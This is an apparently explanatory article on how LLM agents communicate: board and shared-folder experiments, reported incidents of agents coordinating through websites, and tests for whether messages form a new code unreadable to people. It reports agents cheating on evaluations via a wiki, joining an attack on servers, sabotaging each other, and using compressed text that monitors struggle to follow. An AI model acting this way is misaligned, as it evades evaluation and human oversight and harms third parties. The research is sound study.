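The researchers took their predictions from work on how people and other animals learn from one another. Individuals tend to rely more on others when learning alone takes a lot of effort or is risky, and what others know is more useful when those others face the same problem.

The researchers varied how hard it was to learn alone by allowing each agent 4, 8, 16 or 32 queries per function. If agents behave like people, they should communicate more when this query budget is small. The researchers also varied how useful the agents could be to each other by giving all five zero, four or all eight functions in common. Agents should communicate more when this task overlap is high. Nobody told the agents which functions they shared, so they could find out only by communicating with each other.

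Agents could gain a lot by sharing their observations. Five agents with eight queries each for the same function have 40 observations between them, more than a single agent gets with the largest budget.

### Which models posted, and which gained

The first comparison used eight queries per function and full overlap. Each model had ten runs with the board and ten without it. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an agent that always predicts zero scores about 0.5.

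| Model | Messages per run | Score without board | Change with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | .679 | +.104 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | .629 | +.314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | .652 | +.113 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | .583 | .000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | .582 | +.023 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.9 | .600 | +.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | .617 | +.012 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.6 | .615 | −.006 |
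| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | .502 | +.019 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | .504 | +.010 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | .577 | +.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | .527 | −.021 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | .443 | +.014 |

Argon's score rose from .629 to .943. The functions have a variance of about 1, so its average squared error fell from roughly 0.59 to 0.06. Sol and Astra gained about a third as much. The other changes are too small to credit to communication, since the scores of models that never posted changed by up to .021 in either direction.

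Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more, and the OpenAI models rank in the same order on both measures. But Opus and Terra scored almost the same alone, and Opus posted nothing while Terra posted seven messages per run. Argon posted about six times as often as Fable, which scored nearly as well alone. How much a model posts probably depends on how its company trains it as well as on its ability.

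### Posting, reading and benefiting

Fable agents wrote 4.8 messages per run, almost one per agent, but most were final summaries. With this budget, only 4 per cent of Fable agents read anything another agent had written.

Agents that read messages also need to receive usable information in time. In one Astra run, the agents first shared results after using seven of their eight queries on each function, so they could pool their results but could hardly plan any new queries together. In an Argon run with the same functions, one agent asked the others early on to "HOLD your queries". They waited for its first results and then tested inputs that complemented them. Eichhorn and colleagues picked these two runs as illustrations, but the difference between the runs could plausibly explain why Argon gained three times as much as Astra from fewer messages.

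The content of the messages fits this account. Statements of fact made up 92 per cent of what Fable's agents wrote, and they never asked for information or answered a request. Argon's agents gave instructions in 18 per cent of their message segments, about twice the rate of Astra's and Sol's. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under study, assigned these labels, and no human labelled the messages independently as a check.

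### Did the predictions hold?

The researchers varied budget and overlap for five models: Luna, Terra, Fable, Sol and Astra. Luna never posted. As predicted, the other four posted more on average when they shared functions, but the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at some budgets, Sol.

Sol's agents seem to have started posting messages without knowing whether it would help, then posted many more if the others' data matched theirs. With 16 queries per function, they posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading one from another agent, whether or not they shared any functions. After that, they posted 7.7 more when they shared no functions and 31.8 more when they shared all of them.

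The results gave less support to the prediction that agents would post more when they had smaller query budgets. Terra and Fable did, but Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries and less with only 4, when they should have needed help most. This may be because every agent in a group had the same budget, so agents that needed more data also had less to offer. With 4 queries, Sol and Astra often asked for general advice but rarely for specific data. With 32, some agents decided they had enough data of their own. Eichhorn and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory, and each combination of budget and overlap had only ten runs per model.

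### A note in a folder

Telling agents about a message board is a fairly strong hint to communicate. The version with an unannounced shared folder used a weaker hint, a note from the fictitious "Agent 006" asking others to post their task numbers and observations in the folder.

When agents had only four or eight queries per function, every Sol and Astra group left messages in the folder. Terra agents wrote fewer messages, and Fable agents wrote hardly any. Luna agents wrote none in 30 runs, even though 149 of the 150 came across the note. Some Fable agents wrote in their reasoning that the request was irrelevant or might be untrustworthy.

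When the folder was empty, no agent attempted to communicate. The paper does not give the number of runs in this control, so agents might still occasionally start communicating on their own. But the contrast with Sol and Astra is large, so the note most likely started the exchanges.

The prompt helped lead the agents to the note. It told them to explore the whole workspace, "including all subdirectories", and to read any text files. It also opened by giving each agent a three-digit ID, a hint that there may be others. The agents chose to answer the request in the note, but "spontaneous" is too strong a word for this result if it means that they made contact without any outside prompt.

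Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge that both set-ups gave the agents a way to communicate. They also used only one kind of task and groups of five copies of the same model. Posting and reading did not use up any of the agents' queries, and no agent had a reason to mislead another. The researchers recorded what agents posted and read, but did not systematically track whether they used it.

Agents can make contact without a board or a planted note if they have a strong enough reason. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a Claude model that each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first, and they soon began to sabotage one another's work. In many runs that ended peacefully, they agreed on a truce by leaving apologies and proposals in text files or in the comments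 attached to code changes.

Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. Some truces may have involved little discussion, because agents could also simply stand down. The three Claude models that ignored the message board were different versions, but the contrast suggests they may have lacked a reason to write rather than the ability.

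### Notes to self that other agents read

Abrahamsson and colleagues gave their agents almost no encouragement to communicate. In their arithmetic experiment, two of the four agents needed each other's numbers, but the shared store started empty and no prompt mentioned other agents.

A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original system or its results. Before comparing outcomes, the two researchers exchanged digital fingerprints of their files, so neither could change anything unnoticed after seeing the other's results. The first researcher departed from the planned order by doing most of the original runs after seeing some early figures from the second version. The later tests of private stores and of the instruction to check the workspace again followed the planned order.

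The table shows how many usable runs had at least one agent reading an entry that another had written.

| Model | Original | Rebuilt, same wording | Rebuilt, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | No usable runs |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 50 |
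| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 50 |

The result mostly held with the original wording. The models that read one another's entries in nearly every run were the same as before, as were those that hardly ever did. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 mini, whose reading rate was 28 percentage points lower, and GPT-5.4, which had only one usable run because of rejected replies.

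There was much less contact with the new wording, but it is hard to say how much of the drop the wording caused, because the software that read the agents' replies was also stricter in that version and threw out every Claude Haiku run. In most of GPT-5 nano's 17 runs, the contact was accidental. Two agents saved a value under the same name, such as "calc", and one read back the other's number by mistake. In only two of the 17 runs did an agent read an entry that it had never written itself.

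The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half of the calculation in the 100 original runs. When the researchers put the missing numbers into the store beforehand, both agents found them and gave the right answer in all 50 runs of each version. Gemini could therefore use what was in the store even though it never saved its own half, the opposite of Fable's pattern on the message board.

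It is less clear that the agents meant to communicate. In runs with the instruction to check again, GPT-6 Astra's agents always saved their number, whether the store was shared or secretly private, so a habit of keeping notes is enough to explain the writing. The agents couldn't tell the two kinds of store apart, so this doesn't show what they would have done if they had known about a reader. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, and none of them ran on GPT-6 Astra.

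Whether this counts as unprompted communication depends on whether a message needs an intended reader. Information passed between the agents and changed their answers. But the tasks gave both agents the same names for the two numbers, such as "C_A" and "C_B", so an agent could look up the missing one without suspecting that there was another agent.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

The two best-known cases of unprompted communication happened by accident. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on OpenAI's message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face servers, which host a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier that year, other OpenAI agents used a small German wiki to help one another cheat on evaluation tasks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

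In both incidents, agents used a space as a message board though nobody had offered it to them for that purpose. No agent did this with Eichhorn and colleagues' empty folder. The incidents are therefore better evidence that agents can start communicating by themselves. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because a count of the agents that wrote leaves out those that could have written but didn't.

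Agents were probably active on other sites besides the wiki. OpenAI's statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, refers to "several internet sites". According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though most finds consist of a few posts and many are still unconfirmed.

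### What the wiki log can show

Four independent researchers published the wiki's complete edit history, including pages that a moderator had deleted. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, searched about 13,700 of the edits for words the agents used when passing on information, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", and found them in 31.6 per cent. That share depends heavily on the choice of words, since an earlier list of ordinary terms such as "message" and "reply" matched only 33 edits.

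Murtuza also tested whether agents coordinated the timing of their edits. He took pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from two different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names many times to see what count chance would produce. The first version of the test gave a highly significant result, but only because his program had already discarded every pair by a single agent. All the remaining pairs came from different agents, so the shuffled counts could never match the real one.

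In the corrected test, 88.6 per cent of the pairs came from different agents, which is less than chance would produce. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on. They clearly did pass messages to one another, so the test mainly shows that edit times are a bad measure of communication.

### Shared formats by copying

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used the same log to study where the agents' shared habits came from. A typical username was active for about two hours, and agents remembered nothing from earlier runs. Yet within about a day, agents across the population had common ways of naming themselves and wording their messages.

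The log records the page and the public list of recent edits that each agent could have seen before it wrote. De Marzo and colleagues focused on 1,201 usernames that agents had used to work on the test questions, and studied three choices.

When agents added to an existing page that was new to them, they chose one that appeared in the last 100 edits 89 per cent of the time. A page with a fifth of those edits had about a one-in-five chance of being picked. Agents were only slightly more likely to choose a page that had already attracted many others, unless it was also near the top of the list of recent edits.

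Agents also had to choose a username. They built names from parts, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08", and the 1,201 names contain only 256 different parts. If two in ten recent names included "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too.

The last choice was how to word a message. De Marzo and colleagues compared 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. They describe the chance that an agent uses form A as

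P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent uses A or B out of habit, regardless of the page. Suppose A is "R4" and B is "#4", with μ_A at 5 per cent and μ_B at 4 per cent. If three of the four uses on a page are "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.75, or about 73 per cent.

When the page and recent usage elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time. As a result, each page became fairly consistent, but the forms varied between pages. Unlike the players in the naming game, these agents earned no points for matching. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, which may be enough to explain why the agents followed the page.

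Simple simulations of copying reproduce much of the pattern. The simulation of page choice is the most convincing because its only adjustable number, the rate at which agents create new pages, comes directly from the log. It predicts that 8.4 per cent of pages attract at least ten agents, and the actual figure is 9.7 per cent. The simulation of usernames is a weaker test. It reproduces the number of different name parts, but De Marzo and colleagues chose its rate of invention partly to match that number.

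The log doesn't record what agents read, so the evidence for copying is a correlation. Agents on the same page were often working on the same question at about the same time, and some may have written alike because they had similar instructions. This is a bigger concern for number formats than for arbitrary labels like "#4", though several agents could have separately invented an abbreviation as obvious as "R4".

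If copying is the main cause, whoever writes first has a large influence, but more over some choices than others. In the formula, habit pulls each page towards a fixed mix of the two forms, and the pull is stronger when μ_A and μ_B are larger. Their sum averages 0.09 for names coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capital letters and number formats. An early writer could therefore have settled fairly easily whether a page said "R4" or "#4", but would have had less lasting success in getting agents to stop writing "CONFIRMED" in capitals.

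## How can researchers tell a new code from compressed English?

Agents on the German wiki picked up "#4" from one another, yet anyone who knows that their test had rounds can read it. Many stranger messages also have ordinary explanations. A researcher has at least five to rule out before calling something a new code:

- Abbreviation: agents drop letters or words that a reader can restore.
- Jargon: agents use technical terms, sometimes with nothing definite for the terms to refer to.
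- Metaphor: agents describe one thing as another, and the comparison is clear only to those who know the situation.
- Copying: an agent repeats a form because it has just read it, whether or not the form still means anything.
- Degraded text: the writing loses its grammar or content, and nothing takes their place.

Researchers can ask where a reader would find the key to understanding a message. For an abbreviation, a technical term or a metaphor, the key is mostly in ordinary language and general knowledge. For a new code, it is in the group's earlier activity, where the group fixed the meanings. Degraded text has no key. Copying can spread any of these forms, so it explains why a form is common but not what it means.

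### Sorting some reported examples

| Example | Likeliest explanation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "R4" and "#4" on the wiki | Abbreviation, spread by copying | The topic makes both readable, and agents mostly used the form already on the page |
| "A paper that ate three cold hands" | Metaphor with a local meaning | One definition makes the phrase fairly clear |
| "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" | Jargon and metaphor | All the words are human, and nobody has shown that other agents acted on the sentence |
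| Emoji and near-empty messages between two copies of Claude Opus 4 | Degraded text | The copies had no task and little to tell each other |
| "EGGEEEGEEGGEEG", which DeepSeek read into GPT-5's indentation | No message | GPT-5 had not hidden anything there |
| "@D8fB" in GlossoGen | Probably a new code | People couldn't read the language, but agents acted on it and newcomers learned it from use |
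| "A B A" for a small red circle | New code | English gives no clue to the meaning, yet receivers did much better than guessing |

"Cold hands" is both a metaphor and a convention that the town shared. Most of what people found opaque in Emergence World seems to be a similar mix. According to SmarterArticles, Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts and found "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor". He compared them to *Finnegans Wake*, which is famously hard to read although James Joyce built it from human languages. None of this supports Fernández de Lis's headline that agents invent a language "to shut humans out".

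Labels like those in the table are still judgements from reading transcripts. Four tests can put them on firmer ground.

### Does the message depend on what the sender knows?

If a message means something, it should vary with the sender's situation. Researchers measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the situation:

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M)

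S is what the sender sees, and M is the message. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before anyone reads the message, and H(S | M) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Suppose a sender sees one of four equally likely objects and has a different signal for each. Before the message, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Afterwards it is zero, because each signal leaves only one possible object. The signals therefore carry 2 bits. Weaker codes carry less:

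| Code for four objects | Mutual information | Receiver's best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| A different signal for each object | 2 bits | 100% |
| Two objects share a signal, the others have their own | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| The same signal for everything | 0 bits | 25% |

To get a baseline, the researcher shuffles the recorded messages among the trials. Each signal still appears as often as before, but it no longer depends on the object. With many trials, the mutual information falls nearly to zero, though not exactly, because some random pairings look like a pattern. For the four-object code, the mutual information after shuffling averages about 0.065 bits with 100 trials and 0.0065 bits with 1,000.

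Larger codes need far more data to measure reliably. Talebirad and colleagues used eight objects and 27 messages, so a perfect code would carry 3 bits. If a sender picked among those messages at random for 200 rounds, the estimated mutual information between objects and messages would still be about 0.77 bits, a quarter of the maximum, even though the messages carried no information about the objects. The right baseline is therefore the estimate from shuffled messages in the same run, rather than zero.

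Researchers can also train a simple statistical program to predict the situation from the messages. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with agents that had learned to communicate from nothing. Two agents on a five-by-five grid had to work together to pick up the more valuable of two items, but each saw the value of only one. The program predicted facts such as an item's position from the agents' signals more accurately than chance.

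Such a result can have an innocent explanation. These agents saw only the nine squares around them, so a signal that merely gave the sender's own position would also help to predict where the item was. The way to check is to ask how much the message adds once the sender's position is known:

I(message; item position | sender's position)

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) includes a check of this type in its definition of a message about the sender. The message must carry far more information about the sender's state than about its partner's. Once the sender's state is known, the message should carry almost no information about a second number the sender can also see.

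Researchers can't use mutual information to distinguish a new code from English, since "the red one" carries as many bits as "A B A". Scoring each message separately also underestimates the information in codes that spread a meaning over several messages. A more basic problem in an open-ended town is that nobody has a list of the situations an agent might be writing about.

### Does the message change what the receiver does?

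A message can vary with the sender's situation even if every other agent ignores it. To test whether the receiver uses it, researchers save the state of the run just before the receiver acts. They then restart from that state many times, sometimes with the original message and sometimes with a different one from the same run. Repeats are necessary because a language model may act differently each time, even when the message is the same. If, in most repeats, a doctor in GlossoGen's medical game gave treatment X after one message and treatment Y after the other, the message would be affecting the doctor's choice.

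The cruder version removes messages altogether. Wu and Xiao write the effect as

Δ = R_with messages − R_without messages

where R is the average reward. A large drop shows that the channel matters. But cutting it also puts the receiver in an unfamiliar situation, and it may do badly for that reason alone.

Wu and Xiao faced a similar problem when they studied agents that received a copy of their own last message. Switching the copy off would have both removed the information and changed the form of the input. They therefore trained another group whose feedback line carried the same agent's message from a different episode. The line carried as many messages as before, with each signal just as common, but the messages were unrelated to the current episode. Researchers can run a similar control with language-model agents by delivering a real message from the wrong round.

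According to Baronchelli, words such as "HOLD" and "STOP" acquired "practical force" on the message board that OpenAI's agents used. Replaying those moments without the word could confirm this, but it wouldn't show that the agents had given "HOLD" a new meaning, because a language model can already follow the ordinary English instruction "hold".

This test can also miss real communication. A receiver may learn something that it won't need until an hour later, or that confirms what it was already going to do. And agents can share information without sending messages. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that agents that couldn't send signals could still learn from watching a partner move, so the researchers normally made the agents invisible to each other in the item game.

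### Who can read it?

The test that bears most directly on new codes is to show the message to outsiders. Each outsider gets the message and a set of possible meanings, so that the researcher can compare the score with guessing. It matters a lot which readers succeed:

| Who reads the message correctly | What that suggests |
|---|---|
| People who haven't seen the history | Ordinary English or an obvious abbreviation |
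| Various models without the history, but not people | Compression that relies on what models learned in training |
| Mostly fresh copies of the sender's model | A habit of that model |
| Only readers who have seen the history | A convention or code from this run |
| Nobody, even with the history | The key is outside the log, or there is no meaning |

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents without keeping them readable for humans. The models mixed words from several languages with emoji, arrows and mathematical symbols. Models can read the resulting text, which the researchers call BabelTele, but people mostly can't.

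BabelTele is far from normal prose. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and across eight models it ranged from 7 to 15 for the original passages and from 109 to 301 for the BabelTele versions. On 30 multiple-choice questions about ten texts, university students did worse with BabelTele than with the originals, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. In larger tests, texts cut to 27.9 per cent of their length kept 99.5 per cent of their meaning by the researchers' measure.

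Models could read BabelTele without a codebook or any history with the writer, so it is not a new language, though it is easy to mistake for one. When GPT-5.4 compressed the texts, six models answered between 89 and 94 per cent of questions about them correctly, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for the originals. When Kimi compressed them, the same six models scored between 69 and 77 per cent. The models therefore decode the text mostly through training they have in common, though some writers use that shared training better than others. A test like this also needs a control in which models see only the questions, because a model may guess well or remember the story.

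Zhu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 work together using messages of this kind. The pair used 44 per cent fewer tokens and kept 99.7 per cent of their usual score. A team of agents could therefore be unreadable to people from its first message without having invented a code.

A count of unknown words is a poor measure of how new a language is, because an invented word can still be easy to understand. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), a sender described one of ten images so that a receiver could pick it out. The models are old now, and GPT-4o was the best of them. When limited to a single word, it often made one up without being told to. An automatic check of dictionaries and word lists counts "Laptopcat" and "Surfdog" as new words, but someone looking at the ten images would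 have little trouble telling which one each word describes.

In another version, GPT-4o had to invent a compact language and describe a flag in one word. Fifteen people who had never seen its word list picked the right flag 43 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. Many of the invented words blended ordinary ones, which probably helped them.

The researchers also asked senders to make their descriptions hard for outsiders to follow. The table shows how often different readers identified the flag that GPT-4o had described.

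| Reader | With the sender's word list | With a word list it made itself | Unaware of any special language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 31% |

The sender's list added 27 percentage points for GPT-4o and 51 for Qwen2-VL. Part of the language was therefore new to both, but another copy of GPT-4o could work out much more of it without the list than Qwen2-VL could. Carmeli and colleagues conclude that similar models can independently develop languages that outsiders find unintelligible. That seems too strong, since even people who didn't know they were reading a special language did three times as well as guessing.

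These outsiders also had a hard job because they saw only one description at a time and nobody told them it was a puzzle. A codebreaker with hundreds of descriptions and the right answers would do better. Wu and Xiao suggest giving a language model many examples of messages, paired with the situations agents sent them in, and asking it to describe the structure. Calling messages "unreadable" means little unless the researcher also reports who tried to read them, what information they had and how long they spent.

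### How much fits into five characters?

A simple calculation shows why a reader may need the history. Suppose a code uses five characters from a set of 64. There are 64⁵ = 2³⁰ possible messages, or about 1.07 billion, so a single message can carry at most

5 × log₂ 64 = 30 bits

If each word of a 20-word instruction came from a list of only 1,000 equally likely words, the instruction would carry 20 × log₂ 1,000, or about 199 bits. Grammar and context make many words predictable, but even if they cut that figure in half, the remaining 100 or so bits would be more than five characters can hold.

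A short code can pick out one instruction from a stock that both agents already have, much as "page 12, line 3" picks out a sentence for somebody with the same book. If the stock contains 32 equally likely instructions, picking one takes only 5 bits, so a single character from a set of 32 or more would be enough. GlossoGen's "@D8fB" can carry at most about 33 bits with ordinary keyboard characters, so if it replaced a long sentence, most of that sentence's content was already in shared context.

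The rest of the information must be somewhere the receiver can reach, such as its prompt, its notes, earlier messages or its training. A researcher can find out where by giving fresh copies of the receiver different parts of the log and checking which part makes the message readable. If a copy can read "@D8fB" with only the task rules, the message is closer to an abbreviation. If it also needs the discussion from round three, the agents established the meaning during the run. BabelTele depends less on shared history because its texts are much longer and contain most of the information the receiver needs.

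### Do the parts combine to express new meanings?

A list of fixed signals can name only what is on the list. In a compositional code, agents can combine familiar parts to describe something new. The usual measure is topographic similarity, which checks whether similar meanings have similar messages. The researcher takes every pair of objects, counts how far apart their meanings are and how far apart their messages are, and correlates the two sets of distances:

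topographic similarity = ρ( d(sᵢ, sⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ) )

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. As an example, four objects that differ in colour and shape could be described with either of two codes.

| Object | Regular code | Twisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AA |
| Red square | AB | AB |
| Blue circle | BA | BB |
| Blue square | BB | BA |

In the regular code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The messages for any two objects differ in as many letters as the objects differ in features, so the score is 1. In the twisted code, the first letter still gives the colour, but the meaning of the second depends on whether the object is red or blue. Its score is −0.5 even though it carries the same 2 bits and follows a rule, so a low score doesn't prove that a code lacks structure.

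Human languages would also lose points on topographic similarity. Bailey and colleagues point out that the measure handles synonyms and free word order badly. If "A" and "C" both meant red, "AA" and "CA" would differ even though both described a red circle. If order didn't matter, "AB" and "BA" would mean the same thing but differ in every position. They want researchers to keep using the measure but develop versions that cope with such variation.

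The measure also can't show whether a code is new. The initials RC, RS, BC and BS are plainly abbreviated English, and they score 1 as well. For evidence of a new compositional code, a researcher needs both a high score and a test showing that outsiders can't read the messages.

A more direct test is to leave some combinations out of training. The agents first learn to communicate about red circles, red squares and blue circles, and then the sender has to describe a blue square. If the receiver picks it out, the agents are probably combining separate signals for color and shape. The other choices should also include unfamiliar objects, or the receiver can find the blue square by picking the only object it has never heard described.

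Results from networks that started without language show that even this test must be interpreted carefully. Galke and Raviv describe a series of experiments in which every compositional language worked for new objects, but so did languages that scored low on compositionality. A later reanalysis found that the measure used, topographic similarity, had missed structure in languages with several forms for one meaning. Until then, the results had looked like evidence that structure gave neural networks no advantage.

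Open-ended runs usually have no list of objects to hold back. Baronchelli writes that some expressions in Emergence World became patterns for making new ones, which is a sign of productive use. But English also has such patterns. Anyone who knows "safety-first" can make up "price-first", so agents could extend a pattern this way while still using English.

### The Facebook negotiators of 2017

In 2017, researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory used machine learning to train chatbots to bargain with each other. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* reports that when the bots could talk freely as they gradually improved their strategies, their messages drifted away from human language. The bots also learned to bluff, for example by pretending to want something worthless so they could later give it up in exchange for something else.

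The World Economic Forum's article on the Facebook bots doesn't mention a shutdown, although in a popular version of the story Facebook switched them off in alarm. According to the article, the researchers realised they needed to change their model because the bots had moved away from human language. The article calls the episode significant but not a sign of an imminent singularity.

The bots' phrases probably grew more repetitive because training rewarded good deals more than good English. It is less clear whether the result was a language. A repetitive phrase could have stood for a particular offer, or it could have been degraded text that didn't harm the deal. To find out, researchers would have to vary the phrase and check whether the other bot's offer changed, but the article reports no such test. The claim that the system "created its own non-human language" is therefore stronger than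 the account supports.

### Can agents that already know English show anything about new language?

Wu and Xiao raise a more general objection, which applies even when a code passes every test. They ask whether artificial agents can develop communication about themselves. A language model that writes "I" may only be reproducing a pattern from human text, so researchers can't learn from its use of the word where self-reference comes from. Wu and Xiao therefore rule out language models as the agents in such studies, but not as interpreters of the signals that other agents develop.

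Their own agents were small neural networks with no prior language. Each agent in a pair had one of three private states, which it saw only at the first of ten steps. To act correctly, it needed to know both its own state and its partner's. At each step it could send one of seven signals, one of which meant silence. The agents learned to signal their own states, which the task more or less required. They also learned to react when the copy of their last message came back altered, which the task did not directly require. Because they were not trained on text, they could not have learned this from written examples of self-correction.

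Even so, Wu and Xiao describe the human influence as minimal rather than absent, because people designed the task, the networks and the rewards. Training from scratch is also slow, and Bailey and colleagues note that most of this research uses small models in simple worlds.

Agents that develop a code this way can fail to communicate with copies of themselves. The agents of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues had four signals and sent one per step, so each signal carried at most 2 bits. Trained pairs succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. But when the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, the two failed, because each had learned to understand its original partner's signals and not its own. The problem went away when agents also practised with themselves. Copies of a language model start with a shared language, so a fresh copy can often guess what another one means.

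On the origin of language, then, the objection is right. But researchers can still ask a narrower question, which is what a group has added to the language it started with. One way to measure this is

P(two uses match | same group) − P(two uses match | different groups)

The difference between groups is zero if they all use a form their members learned in training, and large if each group settles on its own. A difference of zero doesn't prove that the form came from training, because large groups can amplify a tiny preference until they all agree on the same word. A clear difference between groups with the same model and instructions is much harder to explain unless something that happened inside the groups caused it.

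De Marzo and colleagues made a similar comparison between pages of the wiki instead of groups. Across 17 pairs of competing forms, two uses on the same page matched an average of 19 percentage points more often than two uses on different pages. Habits from training can't explain why the pages differed, but some of the gap may have other causes because the pages dealt with different questions.

The clearest answer to the objection comes from follow-up work by Baronchelli and his co-authors that used featureless objects. Training may have supplied the labels, but it could hardly have determined which label went with which object, so it doesn't explain why separate populations chose differently.

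Whatever their origin, these local additions matter to people who supervise agents. Schmidt Sciences mentions that, besides cheating being difficult to spot, it becomes harder to work out how a team reached its answer, and a person can no longer take over from one of the agents partway through a job. Satya Nitta, the executive chair of Emergence, says that "observability is not the same thing as understandability", and a complete log is of limited use if nobody can follow it.

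A supervisor's options depend on what information is needed to decode the text. Another model can probably translate BabelTele without seeing earlier messages, although it may make mistakes that no human reader would notice. Translating a convention that formed during the run requires the earlier messages, so a monitor that sees only the latest exchange may misread it. If the text has merely degraded, a fluent translation would be worse than none, because it would add a meaning that was never there.

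## What can these experiments not show?

A phrase that passes every test for a new code may still come from a single run. One run can show that agents are able to develop such a code, but not how often they do.

### How often does it happen?

Suppose a researcher carries out one run and the agents coin a shared phrase. The true rate is the share of all such runs in which agents would coin one. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval excludes any rate at which a result this extreme would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If the true rate is *p*, one run succeeds with probability *p*, so the interval starts at 2.5 per cent. Eight runs all succeed with probability *p*⁸, so if they do, the interval starts at about 63 per cent.

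| Runs in which it happened | True rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 12% |

Each of the eight towns in season two of Emergence World ran on a different model or mix of models, so each set-up had only one run and its confidence interval starts at 2.5 per cent. Pooling the towns would make sense if the model hardly mattered. Some towns were much harder to read than others, but with one run per set-up, we can't tell how much of that difference came from the models and how much from luck. The towns also shared a scaffold, so a quirk in its prompts could have produced the same behaviour in all eight.

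Akkil and colleagues repeated their season-one towns, but they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested single agents in simulated workplaces, with 20 runs per model. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank models by how often it occurs.

### Thousands of messages from one run

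Agents used "the ledger remembers" about 5,000 times, which sounds like a large sample. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of those uses were real warnings and what share were habit. If the uses were independent, 5,000 would pin the share down to within about 1.4 percentage points. But agents read and repeat one another, so a later use partly duplicates earlier ones. If every two uses have a correlation of ρ, then *n* uses contain as much information as this many independent ones:

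n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 5,000 uses and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 5,000 / 500.9, or about 10, and the margin of error grows to roughly 31 percentage points. Researchers can't estimate the real correlation from a single run, because doing so requires comparing runs.

Collecting more messages from the same run would barely help, because the effective sample size of a single run cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Spreading the same 5,000 uses over ten runs of 500 would raise the total effective sample size to about 98.

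In the season-one data, the 29 deception flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes, because one false claim sent to five agents counted as five flags.

Dependence also weakens one of the study's main examples of agents influencing each other. Kade, a Claude agent, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town but broke them three times in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At the mixed-town rate, an agent would average 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions and would commit none about a quarter of the time by chance. All three violations also belonged to one quarrel on day ten, when Kade threatened Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice, and then stole from Flora twice. Kade mentioned the fires in its threat, so they probably provoked the violations, but one quarrel isn't enough to measure a change in Kade's behaviour.

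### From a closed world to deployment

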